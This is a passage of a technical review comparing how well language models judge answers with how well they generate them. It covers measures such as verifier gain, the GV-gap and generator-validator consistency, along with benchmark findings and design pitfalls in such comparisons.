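which is the best-of-2 gain divided by the share of answers accepted, for example 9.6/0.74 for Model A. (That its judge accepts 74% of answers and is also right 74% of the time is a coincidence, due to an FPR of exactly one half.) The two measures therefore always have the same sign.

Dividing by s favors strict judges. If Model A's judge accepted one right answer in ten and never a wrong one, the verifier gain would be the full 40 points, but the model would need about 17 attempts per question on average, and the best-of-2 gain would be only 2.4 points. Lu and colleagues describe verifier gain as a bound on what resampling can achieve. They tested it on 144 pairings of a generator with a judge, allowing up to ten attempts per question and keeping the last one if the judge accepted none. Verifier gain predicted the actual gains better with ten attempts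 than with three. This is evidence that it ranks the pairings well, but a correlation doesn't show that the gains have the predicted size. Precision computed over a whole dataset can also overstate the gain. For the version of Model A that is always right or always wrong on each question, pooled precision still gives a verifier gain of 13 points, but resampling would add nothing.

The GV-gap of Song and colleagues is more general. The judge gives each answer a score, a rule turns the score into a weight, and the gap is the accuracy of the weighted answers minus the accuracy of the original ones:

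GV-gap = accuracy after reweighting − accuracy before

Song and colleagues mostly use a filter, which gives an answer a weight of 1 if its score clears a threshold and 0 otherwise. Their models wrote 128 answers to each question. Of 128 answers from Model A, about 77 would be right and 51 wrong. Filtering would leave about 69 right and 26 wrong, an accuracy of 73%. For a yes-or-no filter, the GV-gap is the same as verifier gain, provided that both are computed question by question.

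The gap depends on the rule as well as on the model and the judge. If accepted answers counted only double, Model A's accuracy would rise to 65.5% and its GV-gap would be 5.5 points, with the same verdicts. Song and colleagues also tested a tournament in which the judge compares answers in pairs and the winners advance. With two answers, this is the same as a best-of-2 choice.

The gap is computed before any retraining, because a model fine-tuned on the filtered answers can score higher just by learning the answer format a benchmark requires. That would inflate a before-and-after comparison.

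The relative gap adjusts for how much improvement was still possible:

relative gap = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (1 − accuracy before)

Song and colleagues compute this relative gap for each question and then average. They divide by the room left for improvement because a generator with 99% accuracy can gain at most one point, and its remaining errors are probably subtle. Based on the best-of-2 gain, the relative gap is 9.6/40 = 24% for Model A and 2.25/10 = 22.5% for Model B, so the relative gaps are nearly equal even though the absolute gains differ about fourfold.

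| Measure | Formula | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging minus answering accuracy | (1 − p)(1 − FPR) − p(1 − TPR) | +14.0 points | −1.5 points |
| Best-of-2 gain | p(1 − p)(TPR − FPR) | +9.6 points | +2.25 points |
| Verifier gain | p(1 − p)(TPR − FPR) / s | +13.0 points | +2.4 points |
| Relative gap, best-of-2 | p(TPR − FPR) | 24% | 22.5% |
| Relative gap, filter | p(TPR − FPR) / s | 32.4% | 24.3% |

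When only two answers are available, even a perfect judge reaches a relative gap of just 60% for Model A and 90% for Model B, because two attempts often don't produce a right answer. With a filter and plenty of answers, a perfect judge reaches 100% for both, so the filter version compares strong and weak generators more fairly. On a question that the model always gets right, the relative gap is zero divided by zero, so researchers have to state how they handle such questions.

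### When a large gap is bad news

Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, use the same phrase for almost the opposite quantity:

generation–verification gap = Pass@K − success rate

Pass@K is the share of questions for which at least one of K answers is right, and the success rate is the share for which the judge picks a right one. The gap between them is large when the model produces right answers that the judge fails to find. With two answers per question, Model A has a Pass@2 of 84% and a success rate of 69.6%, a gap of 14.4 points. The judge gains the other 9.6 points of the model's 24-point headroom. If the judge improves while the generator stays the same, this gap shrinks and Song's gap grows by the same amount.

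In a blog post, three of the *Weaver* researchers, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and Chen, report that Llama 3.3 70B answered each question in GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, 100 times. At least one answer was right on 82.8% of the questions (Pass@100), but the most frequent answer was right on only 45.5%, a gap of 37.3 points. They conclude that a model often already "knows" the answer. But much of the gap on this test may be luck, because each question has four options and 100 random guesses would almost certainly include the right one. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B had a higher Pass@100, 95.2%, although its most frequent answer was right on only 30.7% of the questions.

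Weaver, a system built to close the gap between generating and judging, combines more than 30 judges. On GPQA Diamond, the individual judges were right 43–62% of the time. When at least 20 agreed, their collective verdict was right 91% of the time, but when they split evenly it was no better than chance. Weaver converts each judge's score into a yes or no, drops judges that give the same verdict too often, and weights the rest by their estimated reliability.

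Estimating each judge's reliability takes very few labelled answers. If judges make their mistakes independently, the rate at which two of them agree depends only on how reliable each one is and how many answers are right. Agreement rates for enough pairs therefore give enough equations to solve for each judge's reliability. A labelled sample of 1% of the data gives the overall share of right answers and helps set the thresholds. Weaver reached 72.1% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 42.9% for the model's first answer, which closed most of the gap to Pass@100.

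The weak point is the assumption that judges make mistakes independently. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on a 500-problem MATH test were each accepted by at least six of eight judges. Judges that make the same mistakes agree with each other, so they look reliable. Asking more of them, or asking the same one repeatedly, can lower precision if majority voting increases the number of accepted wrong answers by a larger factor than the number of accepted right ones.

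### Agreement between answers and verdicts

Some studies measure whether a model judges its own answers to be correct. In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "what is 7+8?" with 15 and then labelled "7+8=15" false. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) start with this example in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, and call agreement between a model's answers and its judgments of them generator–validator consistency.

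The simplest measure of consistency is the share of its own answers that a model accepts, which is s in the formulas above. Model A would be 74% consistent and Model B 92.5%. A model that accepts every answer would be 100% consistent. If Model A judged its answers perfectly, its consistency would fall to 60%, because it would reject all 40 wrong answers.

Li and colleagues fix the first of these problems with randomisation. For some tasks, the prompt asks at random for either a correct or an incorrect answer, and the model is consistent if its later verdict matches the request. For others, the model must pick its own answer from two options in random order. A model that approves every answer therefore scores 50%. GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, was consistent in 76% of cases.

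The randomised version still doesn't measure ability. If the prompt asks for the correct sum of 7 and 8 and the model writes 16, it counts as consistent only if it then wrongly judges 16 to be correct. Training for consistency can improve ability, though. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca-30B only on examples where its answers and verdicts agreed. Its consistency rose from 60% to 93%, and both its answers and verdicts improved without any labelled data.

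*RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) made the requirement stricter. It considers the whole set of possible answers, including ones the model would seldom give, and measures the correlation between how probable the model finds each answer and how strongly the model says yes to it. Both are on a log-odds scale (the logarithm of the chance of something divided by the chance of its opposite). For example, a small model said that poodles are mammals, yet "mammal" ranked 554th among the paper's examples as a continuation of "A poodle is a kind of".

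Training a model to rank its verdicts in the same order as its answers raised the correlation between the two by 31.8 points out of 100 on average. But on a task of finding a substitute for a word in a sentence, one model became more consistent and nearly useless as a generator. Its correlation rose from 58 to 77, while its accuracy in separating good substitutes from bad by the probability it gave them fell from 78% to 51%.

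Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* that the raw correlation was the wrong target, because an answer's probability depends on both its correctness and how common its wording is. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are both correct names for the same event, so a good judge accepts both, but a good generator says the first far more often.

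The correction compares two prompts, one asking for a correct answer and one for an incorrect answer. Suppose a model is 95% sure that "heart attack" is correct and equally sure that "myocardial infarction" is. When it believes both are correct and is asked for a correct answer, it says "heart attack" 60% of the time and "myocardial infarction" 2% of the time. It has the same preference for the common wording when it believes both are incorrect and is asked for an incorrect answer.

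| | Probability when asked for a right answer | Probability when asked for a wrong answer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heart attack" | 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57 | 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03 | 19 |
| "Myocardial infarction" | 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019 | 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001 | 19 |

The ratio of 19 equals the judge's odds of 0.95 to 0.05, whichever name the model is biased toward. This works only if the bias toward common wording is the same in both cases, which is very hard to check. Rodriguez and colleagues also tried a simpler correction that divides by the text's probability when no question is given. On an instruction-following test, this raised the correlation from 16 to 44 before any training, so a large part of the apparent inconsistency came from word frequency. On a coding test, it lowered the correlation from 34 to 22.

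Rodriguez and colleagues score generating and judging on one scale. They rank the same fixed list of answers twice, once by the generator's probabilities and once by the judge's scores, and measure how often each ranking places a right answer above a wrong one. This measure includes answers the model would almost never write. They acknowledge that they do not show any improvement in the single answer a model would give.

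### Which measure for which purpose

| What someone wants to know | Suitable measure | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to keep the best of a few answers | Best-of-N gain, or DG-DIFF if the model compares the answers side by side | N, and what a perfect judge would gain |
| Whether to retry until an answer passes, or to filter training data | Verifier gain or GV-gap | The share of answers accepted, which determines the cost |
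| Which of several judges is best | TPR − FPR, on the same answers for all of them | Where the wrong answers came from |
| Whether stronger models are better at improving their own work | Relative gap with a filter | The absolute gap, and how the study treats questions the model always gets right |
| How much a better judge could still add | Pass@K minus success rate | K, and the chance of a lucky guess |
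| Whether a model contradicts itself | Generator–validator consistency | The accuracy of both its answers and its verdicts |

Judging accuracy minus answering accuracy suits a narrower case, where someone must accept or reject a single answer from the model and a wrong acceptance is as bad as a wrong rejection. There, following Model B's verdicts is worse than accepting every answer, even though the same verdicts would help in choosing between two answers.

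## Do models judge answers better than they produce them?

On reasoning and knowledge questions, a model that tries to pick the best of its own answers does about as well as a random pick, or a few points better. When a model judges one answer at a time, its verdicts are often less accurate than its own answers to the same questions, mostly because it accepts too many wrong answers. Both patterns appear in models from 2024 and 2026, so much of the disagreement between studies comes from what they measured.

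### Picking the best of its own answers

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic asked models for an answer and then for the probability that the answer was true. Large models gave fairly accurate probabilities, which became more accurate when the models first saw several of their own attempts. But a model can give accurate probabilities and still be a poor judge. If it is right on 60% of questions and rates every answer at 60%, its ratings match its accuracy exactly but don't help anyone tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

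In 2024, Jiang and colleagues compared how well 14 models from Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI judge answers with how well they answer directly. Their measure, DG-DIFF, is the score of the answer a model picks as its best minus the score of a random one.

| Test | Type of question | Questions | Average DG-DIFF | GPT-4-turbo, random answer → own pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School maths problems in words | 1,319 | −0.76 points | 93.6% → 94.3% |
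| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 17,944 | −0.99 points | 79.9% → 80.1% |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions | 817 | +0.06 points | 77.4% → 79.1% |
| MT-Bench | Following instructions, marked from 0 to 10 by GPT-4 | 160 | −0.06 marks | Not run |

The study started from the assumption that models are no better at judging answers than at producing them, and tested whether the data could reject it. It reports that the assumption held in 54 of 56 comparisons, but that count includes one that was never run, because GPT-4 would have been grading itself on MT-Bench. The two exceptions were LLaMA-2 70B and GPT-3.5-turbo on TriviaQA, where judging beat answering by 3.2 and 2.1 points, respectively.

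Failing to reject the assumption in a test like this is weak evidence that it is true, because a test of this size would often miss a real advantage of a point or two. LLaMA-2 70B also gained 2.2 points on GSM8K, but the result did not count as significant because luck alone would produce a gain that large 12% of the time.

A few weak models also pulled the averages down. LLaMA-2 7B fell from 37.1% to 20.2% on TriviaQA when it chose among its own answers, and without it the average change would be +0.2 points. On GSM8K, the three chat versions of LLaMA-2 lost between 2.8 and 5.9 points, while the other eleven models gained 0.3 on average. Guessing at random would not lower accuracy on average, so a 17-point fall means that the model picked wrong answers more often than chance or often failed to name a choice, which the scoring rule treats as picking the worst answer.

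The strongest models gained on nearly every test, but only slightly. GPT-4-turbo had only 6.4 points left to gain on GSM8K, and it gained 0.7 of them, or 11%. An average gain near zero can therefore result from either little room to improve or poor judgment.

Jiang and colleagues checked whether better prompts would help the LLaMA-2 chat models, whose results were mostly negative. Doubling or tripling the number of worked examples, or adding explanations to them, made little consistent difference. But two Google models were clearly better at judging answers than at producing them. Flan-T5 XXL scored 5.8 points higher at judging on TriviaQA and 6.0 on TruthfulQA, and Flan-UL2 scored 4.2 and 4.8 points higher. Their initial training included filling gaps in text, whereas most language models learn only to predict the next word. Jiang and colleagues suggest that next-word training may favour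 producing answers over judging them, but the Flan models also learned from different data, so the comparison can't establish the cause.

Newer models have more to gain from choosing among their own answers on harder questions. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain had models answer each of 86 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, eight times and then pick one of their own answers. GPT-5.4-mini had at least one right answer on 54.7% of the problems but picked a right one on only 41.9%. Jain calculates that it achieved 36% of the possible gain from choosing, while Gemini-3.5-flash achieved 43%.

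The same figures also show a positive GD gap. If the headroom is measured from the accuracy of a single answer, that accuracy must have been about 34.7%, since 41.9 is 36% of the way from 34.7 to 54.7. GPT-5.4-mini's own picks therefore added about 7 points, more than any model gained in the 2024 study, although 7 points on this test is only about six problems. Jain's cliff is the part of the headroom that the judge fails to capture, so it can occur alongside a positive GD gap.

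In a study of 37 models on nine benchmarks, Lu and colleagues found that adding a verifier helped least when models checked their own answers. More accurate models did not gain more from checking themselves. One possible reason is that reasoning models already check their work while they solve a problem. Lu and colleagues searched the models' outputs for phrases such as "let me check" and "that's wrong", which appeared in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 and 73% from DeepSeek, but in only 1–2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. It would take a further experiment to show that these apparent checks catch errors.

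### Verdicts on one answer at a time

The negative results come mainly from studies that ask models for a verdict on a single answer. *The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested four models on TriviaQA and found that they judged answers less accurately than they answered the questions. The models also sometimes judged answers correctly when they lacked the knowledge to answer the question, which Oh and colleagues treat as a reason to doubt the judgments. Some of these judgments may be lucky, since a yes-or-no guess is often right. In other cases, the model may have recognised a name it could not recall, which would be a real advantage of judging.

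*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* extends the finding to multiple-choice questions, program writing and multi-step problems. The models it tests as judges accept right solutions more reliably than they reject wrong ones, and they miss small, local errors in solutions that are nearly right. Giving them explicit criteria made their verdicts more accurate.

A comparison of two accuracies can mislead, but on one kind of question a negative result is hard to explain away. Suppose that each question has a single right answer that is easy to recognise, such as a number. A judge could then ignore the proposed answer, solve the question itself, and accept the proposed answer only if the two match. Whenever the judge's own solution is right, its verdict is right too. When its own solution is wrong, it can still be right by rejecting a different wrong answer. This gives

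verdict accuracy = a + (1 − a) × d

where a is the share of questions the judge answers correctly and d is the share of the remaining questions on which the proposed answer is wrong in a different way. If a is 80% and d is 30%, the verdicts are right 86% of the time. They can never be right less than 80% of the time, whatever mix of right and wrong answers the test contains.

A model that judges answers to such questions less accurately than it answers them is therefore failing to use an ability it has. This argument assumes that the judge has as much room to reason as the solver, which isn't true if the judge must reply with a single word. The argument also works less well for TriviaQA, where the same answer can be worded in several ways.

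Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Can LLMs Judge Better Than They Generate?*, had models answer questions and judge their own answers. Each question came with a passage that was the only source of information, so differences in background knowledge could not explain any gap between the two. Across two models, answering was more accurate than judging on three of four benchmarks. The exception was MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts.

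The models gave the passage three to five times less attention when judging an answer than when producing one, and they barely attended to the answer they were judging. Attention here means the internal weights that set how much each earlier word influences the next output. These weights are only a rough guide to what a model relies on, but the pattern is consistent with models judging answers by how plausible they look and doing little to check them.

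The exception may come from the measure. Subtracting answering accuracy from judging accuracy favours judging when the model makes more mistakes in its answers, and questions that combine several facts are generally harder. The same model could therefore judge more accurately than it answers on MuSiQue, and less accurately on the other three, without being any better at reading.

### Whether good answerers make good judges

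People often choose a model as a judge because it answers test questions well. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) examined whether this is a sound rule. Eleven models, including Llama 3.1 405B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large 2, answered 100 questions from each of 21 tasks and also judged three weaker models' answers to the same questions.

Models with higher answering scores tended to have higher judging scores, and each judge did much better on questions it could answer. On MMLU Pro, a multiple-choice exam in 14 subjects, Llama 3.1 405B had a judging F1 score of 88.8 on questions it had answered correctly and 32.7 on the rest. F1 combines precision with the true positive rate and gives no credit for rejecting a wrong answer.

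Much of that difference came from the answers under review. When a judge can answer a question, the weaker models often get it right too, and the judges did best when reviewing right answers. On the three datasets that Lin and colleagues report in detail, every judge accepted too many answers, by an average of 11 to 22 points depending on the judge. On a creative-writing test, the excess was 23 to 36 points.

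To remove this effect, Lin and colleagues analyzed individual questions. They measured how strongly the judge's answering a question correctly was associated with its giving a correct verdict, after adjusting for whether the answer under review was right. A value of 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect one. Of the 33 values, 25 were below 0.3 and none was above 0.5.

The weak link between answering and judging undermines the habit of choosing a judge by its answering scores, but it doesn't show which ability is stronger. A model could answer 60% of questions correctly and judge 90% of answers correctly, or the reverse, with no link between the two.

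The link became much stronger when the judge received its own answer as a reference, with the values rising by about 0.35 on average and 22 of the 33 now above 0.5. Most of this rise is nearly automatic, because a judge that compares answers with its own will be right mainly when its own answer is right. On MMLU Pro, the method improved verdicts only for judges that could correctly answer more than about half of the questions. A judge that is usually wrong will reject many right answers because they don't match its own.

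Training experiments also show that improving one ability does not necessarily improve the other. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that when a model got better at answering, its ability to check those answers did not show a matching improvement, whereas learning to check did improve its reasoning. Bandyopadhyay's results agree only on the first point. Fine-tuning a model to answer made it too ready to accept answers, but fine-tuning it to judge made its own answers worse. The studies used different tasks, and neither result is likely to hold for every way of training.

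### Marking proofs

A judge has to follow a mathematical proof's argument to check it. Solving the problem again and comparing results doesn't work, because two correct proofs may look nothing alike. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected 80 recent problems from contests such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 solutions, and experts spent more than 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps as right or wrong.

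Each of the three models then graded its own solutions. On all but a few problems, the model graded a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly. Pandit and colleagues concluded that checking a solution tends to be easier than writing one, and that a judge may not need to be as strong as the model it checks.

The comparison sets a low bar, because a judge that accepted every step would score exactly as high as the generator. GPT-4.1 marked the solutions of all three models, and its published scores imply that it accepted about 98% of the right steps and rejected only about 14% of the wrong ones. It would still have marked about 63% of all the steps correctly, compared with the 58% that the generators got right.

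The marking rules also help the judge. The experts counted a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake, so a judge that finds one error can mark several later steps correctly by tracing which ones depend on it. The share of correct steps is also a poor measure of whether a model can solve a problem. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote more than half of its steps correctly, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout.

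Stronger judges did far better than GPT-4.1, whose average accuracy on right and wrong steps was 56.2%, compared with 86.5% for GPT-5. The weakest judges marked nearly every step as right, and judges ranked roughly in order of their ability to solve hard problems. Pandit and colleagues inferred from this that a judge may need a certain level of solving ability, which would limit how much weaker than the generator it can be.

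Judges also improved when they reasoned more. Raising the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, from low to high increased its score from 61.5 to 74.6 on a 0-to-100 scale that combines accuracy on right steps with accuracy on wrong ones. Taking a majority vote among up to 16 quick verdicts from the smaller gpt-oss-20B made no meaningful difference. A study that asks for quick verdicts may therefore find that a model judges less well than a study that lets the same model reason at length.

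Models from 2026 still have this weakness. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the best judge of model-written proofs, with 65.1 on a similar combined score, and the main difficulty was rejecting invalid proofs. To get credit for rejecting a proof, the judge also had to locate the error and give a sound reason. Scores based on verdicts alone were much higher, because a judge can reject a bad proof for a reason unrelated to its flaw.

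Smaller models can judge proofs almost as accurately as the strongest ones. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) compared four open models with two of the strongest commercial ones on human-graded competition proofs. The smaller open models were at most about 10% less accurate, but they contradicted themselves up to 25% more often when they judged the same proof again. A set of specialised prompts raised their accuracy by up to 9.1%, enough for Qwen3.5-35B to match Gemini 3.1 Pro. A model's poor result as a judge may therefore partly reflect its prompt, and a better prompt could reverse a measured gap between judging and producing answers.

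Results on research-level proofs are similar. *TCS-BENCH* (2026) contains 300 tasks from theoretical computer science, and GPT 5.6 Pro proved 68% of them. When one model critiqued another's proofs, correct proofs scored higher than incorrect ones about 85–90% of the time. The two percentages aren't on the same scale, but the second shows that model judges can be useful on problems that the best models often fail to solve.

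### Bad reasoning that reaches the right answer

Solving a problem again tells a judge whether the final answer is right, but it can hide faults in the argument that leads there. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, built a test in which this shortcut always fails. They took school and competition mathematics problems with correct solutions and damaged the reasoning in four ways while keeping the final answer:

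- removing a fact from the question that the solution needs
- shuffling the steps
- deleting an essential step
- replacing the argument with a circular one

This produced 1,001 flawed solutions. Nine reasoning models, from OpenAI's o1 to GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, graded them from 0 to 3, with 3 reserved for flawless solutions. The models also solved the original problems and graded two control sets. The researchers gave 195 people similar tasks, using only the school-level problems.

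| Task | Nine models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the problem | 94.7% or more | 80.8% |
| Recognise a sound solution | 90.5% or more | 83.1% |
| Reject a solution with bad reasoning and a wrong answer | 97.4% or more | 80.3% |
| Reject a solution with bad reasoning and a right answer | 25.2% to 83.4% | 74.5% |

On the flawed solutions with right answers, o1 scored lowest, GPT-5 scored 51.6%, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 79%, and Claude Fable 5 scored highest. The best recent models did better than the people, even though the models' set also included harder problems, on which they scored lower than on the school-level ones. Claude Fable 5 still gave full marks to one flawed solution in six.

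Sun and colleagues call the difference between solving and grading a production-evaluation gap, but the two scores measure different things. A model got credit for solving a problem if its final answer was right, whatever its reasoning, so it could lose marks as a grader for accepting the kind of argument that earned it full credit as a solver. The grading score also covers only flawed solutions, so it measures how often a judge rejects bad work. Even o1 distinguished somewhat between flawed and sound solutions, giving full marks to 75% of the flawed ones and at least 90% of the sound ones.

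Whether some of these judgments count as failures depends on how strict a grader should be. The models caught most circular arguments and did worst when a step was missing. People also struggled with missing steps, scoring close to chance. In one circular example, Jeff has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The solution uses invented principles to justify its answer, but it also says that 20 is the number which, when doubled to give the cars, "completes the set of 60". GPT-6 Astra treated this as the equation t + 2t = 60 and gave full marks. Sun and colleagues count it as an invented justification because the solution never derives the number. A lenient teacher might also have given full marks, but the instructions told graders to penalise gaps and disordered steps.

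To find out why models accept flawed solutions, the researchers had another model classify the graders' written reasoning. Many graders solved the problem first, saw that the answer matched, and then overlooked the flaw or wrote a false justification for it. This classification agreed with human labels only about three-quarters of the time, and written reasoning may not show what determines the verdict.

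Sun and colleagues tested this more directly in four open models. They took flawed solutions that each model had accepted and raised the final answer by one, leaving the reasoning unchanged. This flipped between 50% and 87% of the verdicts. Replacing only the model's internal representation of the final answer, without changing the text, flipped verdicts at similar rates. The models therefore overlooked the flaws partly because the final answer was correct. The failure rate also varied greatly with the type of flaw.

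Lack of effort doesn't explain the results either. People spent less time grading than solving, while the models wrote more when they graded flawed solutions than when they solved the problems. Specialist judges, including models trained to score each step, rejected only 42–68% of the flawed solutions. Sun and colleagues suspect the cause is training on final answers, because it rewards reaching a right answer but not noticing a bad argument. They did not test different training methods.

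Models can be worse at noticing a faulty problem while solving it than when asked to check it. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) gave models tax cases, some of which contained contradictory facts and should have been declined. While solving, two of the models declined only 7.4% and 43.2% of the contradictory cases. When a separate request asked only whether the facts were consistent, the rates rose to 70.7% and 78.4%. The separate request helped because it made the models consider consistency, which they could skip while solving. These rates cover only the contradictory cases, so the benefit also depends on how often the check correctly accepts consistent ones.

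## What can distort the comparison?

Even when a measure accounts for headroom and base rates, the gap between judging and generating depends on how researchers build the test. Changing only the wrong answers can turn a gap near zero into a large positive one. Smaller choices, such as how much of a solution the judge sees or how a program reads its verdict, also change the result.

### Easy and hard wrong answers

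A model's score as a judge depends on how plausible the wrong answers are. Jiang and colleagues had found almost no gap when models chose among their own answers, so they repeated the test with less plausible wrong answers. On TriviaQA they replaced each wrong answer with the right answer to another question, and on GSM8K they multiplied or divided each wrong number by 100. The replacements were still wrong, so the generation scores did not change. Judging now beat generating by a large margin on TriviaQA, and on GSM8K the gap shifted in judging's favor for every model they tried.

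The models could therefore read a list of options and name one. They mainly lacked the ability to tell their right answers from their own plausible mistakes, which best-of-N selection requires.

How convincing the wrong answers are affects the gain through the false positive rate. Model A from the earlier example answers 60% of questions correctly and accepts 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, which gives a best-of-2 gain of 9.6 points. If the wrong answers were so absurd that it accepted only 5% of them, the gain would be 20.4 points. If they were so convincing that it accepted 95%, the gain would be −1.2 points.

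In *The Generative AI Paradox*, West, Lu and colleagues (2023) made the wrong answers harder to rule out. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 language datasets. Crowd workers judged whether the models' answers were acceptable, and the models then picked a human-written reference answer from a set of options. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one model did better than people at generating answers but worse at choosing them. West and colleagues proposed that models, unlike people, can learn to produce expert-looking work without a matching ability to understand it.

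This "paradox" compares models with people, so it differs from a negative GD gap. A model could choose better than it writes and still fit the paradox if the gap between choosing and writing is larger in people.

The shortfall also depended on the wrong options. The XSUM dataset consists of news articles with very short summaries. When the wrong options were summaries of other articles, GPT-4 picked the right summary every time. In the hard version, the wrong options were summaries GPT-4 wrote after the researchers had changed up to two names or similar details in the article. GPT-4's accuracy fell to 19%, while people remained consistently accurate.

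Simple confusion can't explain a score of 19%, since random picks would score higher with up to five options. GPT-4 seems to have preferred the wrong summaries, which it had written itself, to the right ones written by people. Crowd workers in the same study also often preferred GPT-4's responses to human ones, citing their length, style and detail. Part of the drop may therefore come from a preference for a certain style of writing, or for the model's own work.

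A study of self-improvement should use the model's own answers, and a ranking of judges needs the same set of answers for every judge. Both should report which model wrote the answers, since flaws are harder to find in a stronger model's work.

### The final answer or the whole solution

Some judges see only a final answer, while others see the reasoning that led to it. In Jiang and colleagues' study, the GSM8K judge compared four worked solutions but the TriviaQA judge compared short answers, so the gaps on the two tasks don't measure quite the same thing.

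Showing a judge the reasoning behind an answer can help or hurt its judgment. According to *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), the reasoning is a useful sign of whether the answer is correct when the two match in quality. Models trained on final answers alone often reach right answers through flawed steps, which makes their reasoning a less reliable sign. Following a long chain of reasoning also takes more ability than checking an answer, because the judge has to verify every step.

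The marking scheme can also distort the comparison. Suppose a solution contains two errors that cancel out, so its final number is right. A careful judge rejects the solution, but is marked wrong if the answer key covers only the final number. The judging score drops because the judge was asked about the whole solution but marked only on its final number.

A correct final answer can also lead a judge to accept flawed reasoning. Sun and colleagues tested judges on solutions with bad reasoning but right answers. They also trained a small classifier, known as a probe, on the internal activations of gpt-oss-20B to estimate whether a solution's reasoning was sound. The probe was right about 89% of the time on solutions that the model had graded correctly, but less than half the time on flawed solutions that the model had accepted.

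The researchers then trained probes for ten points along the model's reasoning. For the flawed solutions that the model went on to accept, the probes' estimated probability that the reasoning was sound started near 50% and rose above 80% just before the verdict, and more thinking made these verdicts worse. The estimate fell instead when the researchers swapped in the internal representation of a wrong final answer.

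The probe is weaker evidence than the swap. It was trained on cases where the model's verdict was always correct, so it may predict the verdict rather than the truth. If so, it was bound to fail on the flawed solutions that the model accepted. The evidence from the swap doesn't depend on what the probe predicts, because the swap also changed the model's verdicts.

To control for these effects, researchers can ask the judge either whether the answer is right or whether the argument is valid, and score it only on that question. For questions with a short answer, they can also run the test with and without the reasoning.

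### Solving the question again

When a model judges an answer by solving the question again and comparing the results, its judging score partly measures its ability to generate answers. The generation and judging scores being compared then partly measure the same ability.

A model that judges its own answers by solving the question again can show a positive gap from the extra attempt alone. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and has written one right answer and one wrong one. As the judge, it solves the question a third time. In 60% of cases it gets the right result and picks the right answer. In 20% it repeats the earlier mistake and picks the wrong answer. In the other 20% it makes a different mistake, so its result matches neither answer and it guesses. It therefore picks the right answer 70% of the time. If it writes two answers to every question and chooses between them this way,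 its accuracy rises from 60% to 69.6%, since some pairs are both right or both wrong.

That is exactly Model A's best-of-2 gain, yet this judge can only compare two answers. A majority vote among three attempts would give the same result. Jiang and colleagues note that earlier critics made a similar objection, that reported self-improvement on reasoning tasks may be no better than voting. A majority vote with the same number of attempts is therefore the natural baseline, and only a gain beyond it shows a separate skill at judging.

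The model graders in Sun and colleagues' study often solved the problem again when a solution was flawed, but less often when it was sound. Lin and colleagues explicitly told the judge to work out the answer first and then compare it with a reference.

A judge model's training can influence its marking even when the prompt supplies a reference answer. When Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced that answer with a different one, judges tended to follow their training instead of the reference, especially on well-known facts.

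When a model judges an answer by solving the question again, its judging score rises on questions it can answer and falls on the rest. Reporting the two groups separately, as Lin and colleagues do, shows this effect. Another control is to include cases where this shortcut fails, such as proofs or bad arguments for right answers.

### Unequal effort

A best-of-2 comparison measures a single answer against one chosen from two, which takes extra computation to generate the second answer and judge both. Some of the gap therefore comes from that extra computation, which the model could have used for answering instead. This doesn't make the gap wrong, but someone deciding how to use a fixed amount of computation needs to know what the same amount would have achieved without a judge.

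The model may also answer and judge with different settings. Jiang and colleagues used a higher temperature for answering than for judging. The model's most probable answer might have been better than a random sample, so using that answer in the comparison could have made the gap smaller.

A judge that can reason only briefly is also at a disadvantage, as gpt-oss-120B was at low reasoning effort. Lu and colleagues avoided this by having solvers and judges reason before answering, with the same limit of 8,192 tokens. But they also discarded outputs without a final answer in the required format. If a model reached the limit on hard questions, excluding those attempts made its answers look more accurate than they were.

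Judging prompts are usually longer than answering prompts because they contain the answers. Jiang and colleagues thought this might put the judge at a disadvantage, but they saw no clean way to test it, because padding the shorter prompt with filler could affect the model in other ways. They also could not triple the number of worked examples on MT-Bench, because the prompt would have exceeded the LLaMA-2 chat models' 4,096-token limit.

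The fairest design gives both roles the same total compute budget, or plots each role's accuracy against computation. An easier alternative is to report how many tokens each role used.

### Questions seen in training

A model may have seen a test question and its answer during training. West and colleagues expected this to affect generating and judging similarly. That is doubtful for best-of-N selection, because a model that has memorised a question gets it right every time, so the judge has only correct answers to choose from. If Model A had memorised a fifth of the questions and behaved as before on the rest, its gain from selection would fall from 9.6 to 7.7 points. When the test uses planted wrong answers, a judge that has memorised the right answer can reject them more easily, so the generation and judging scores both rise.

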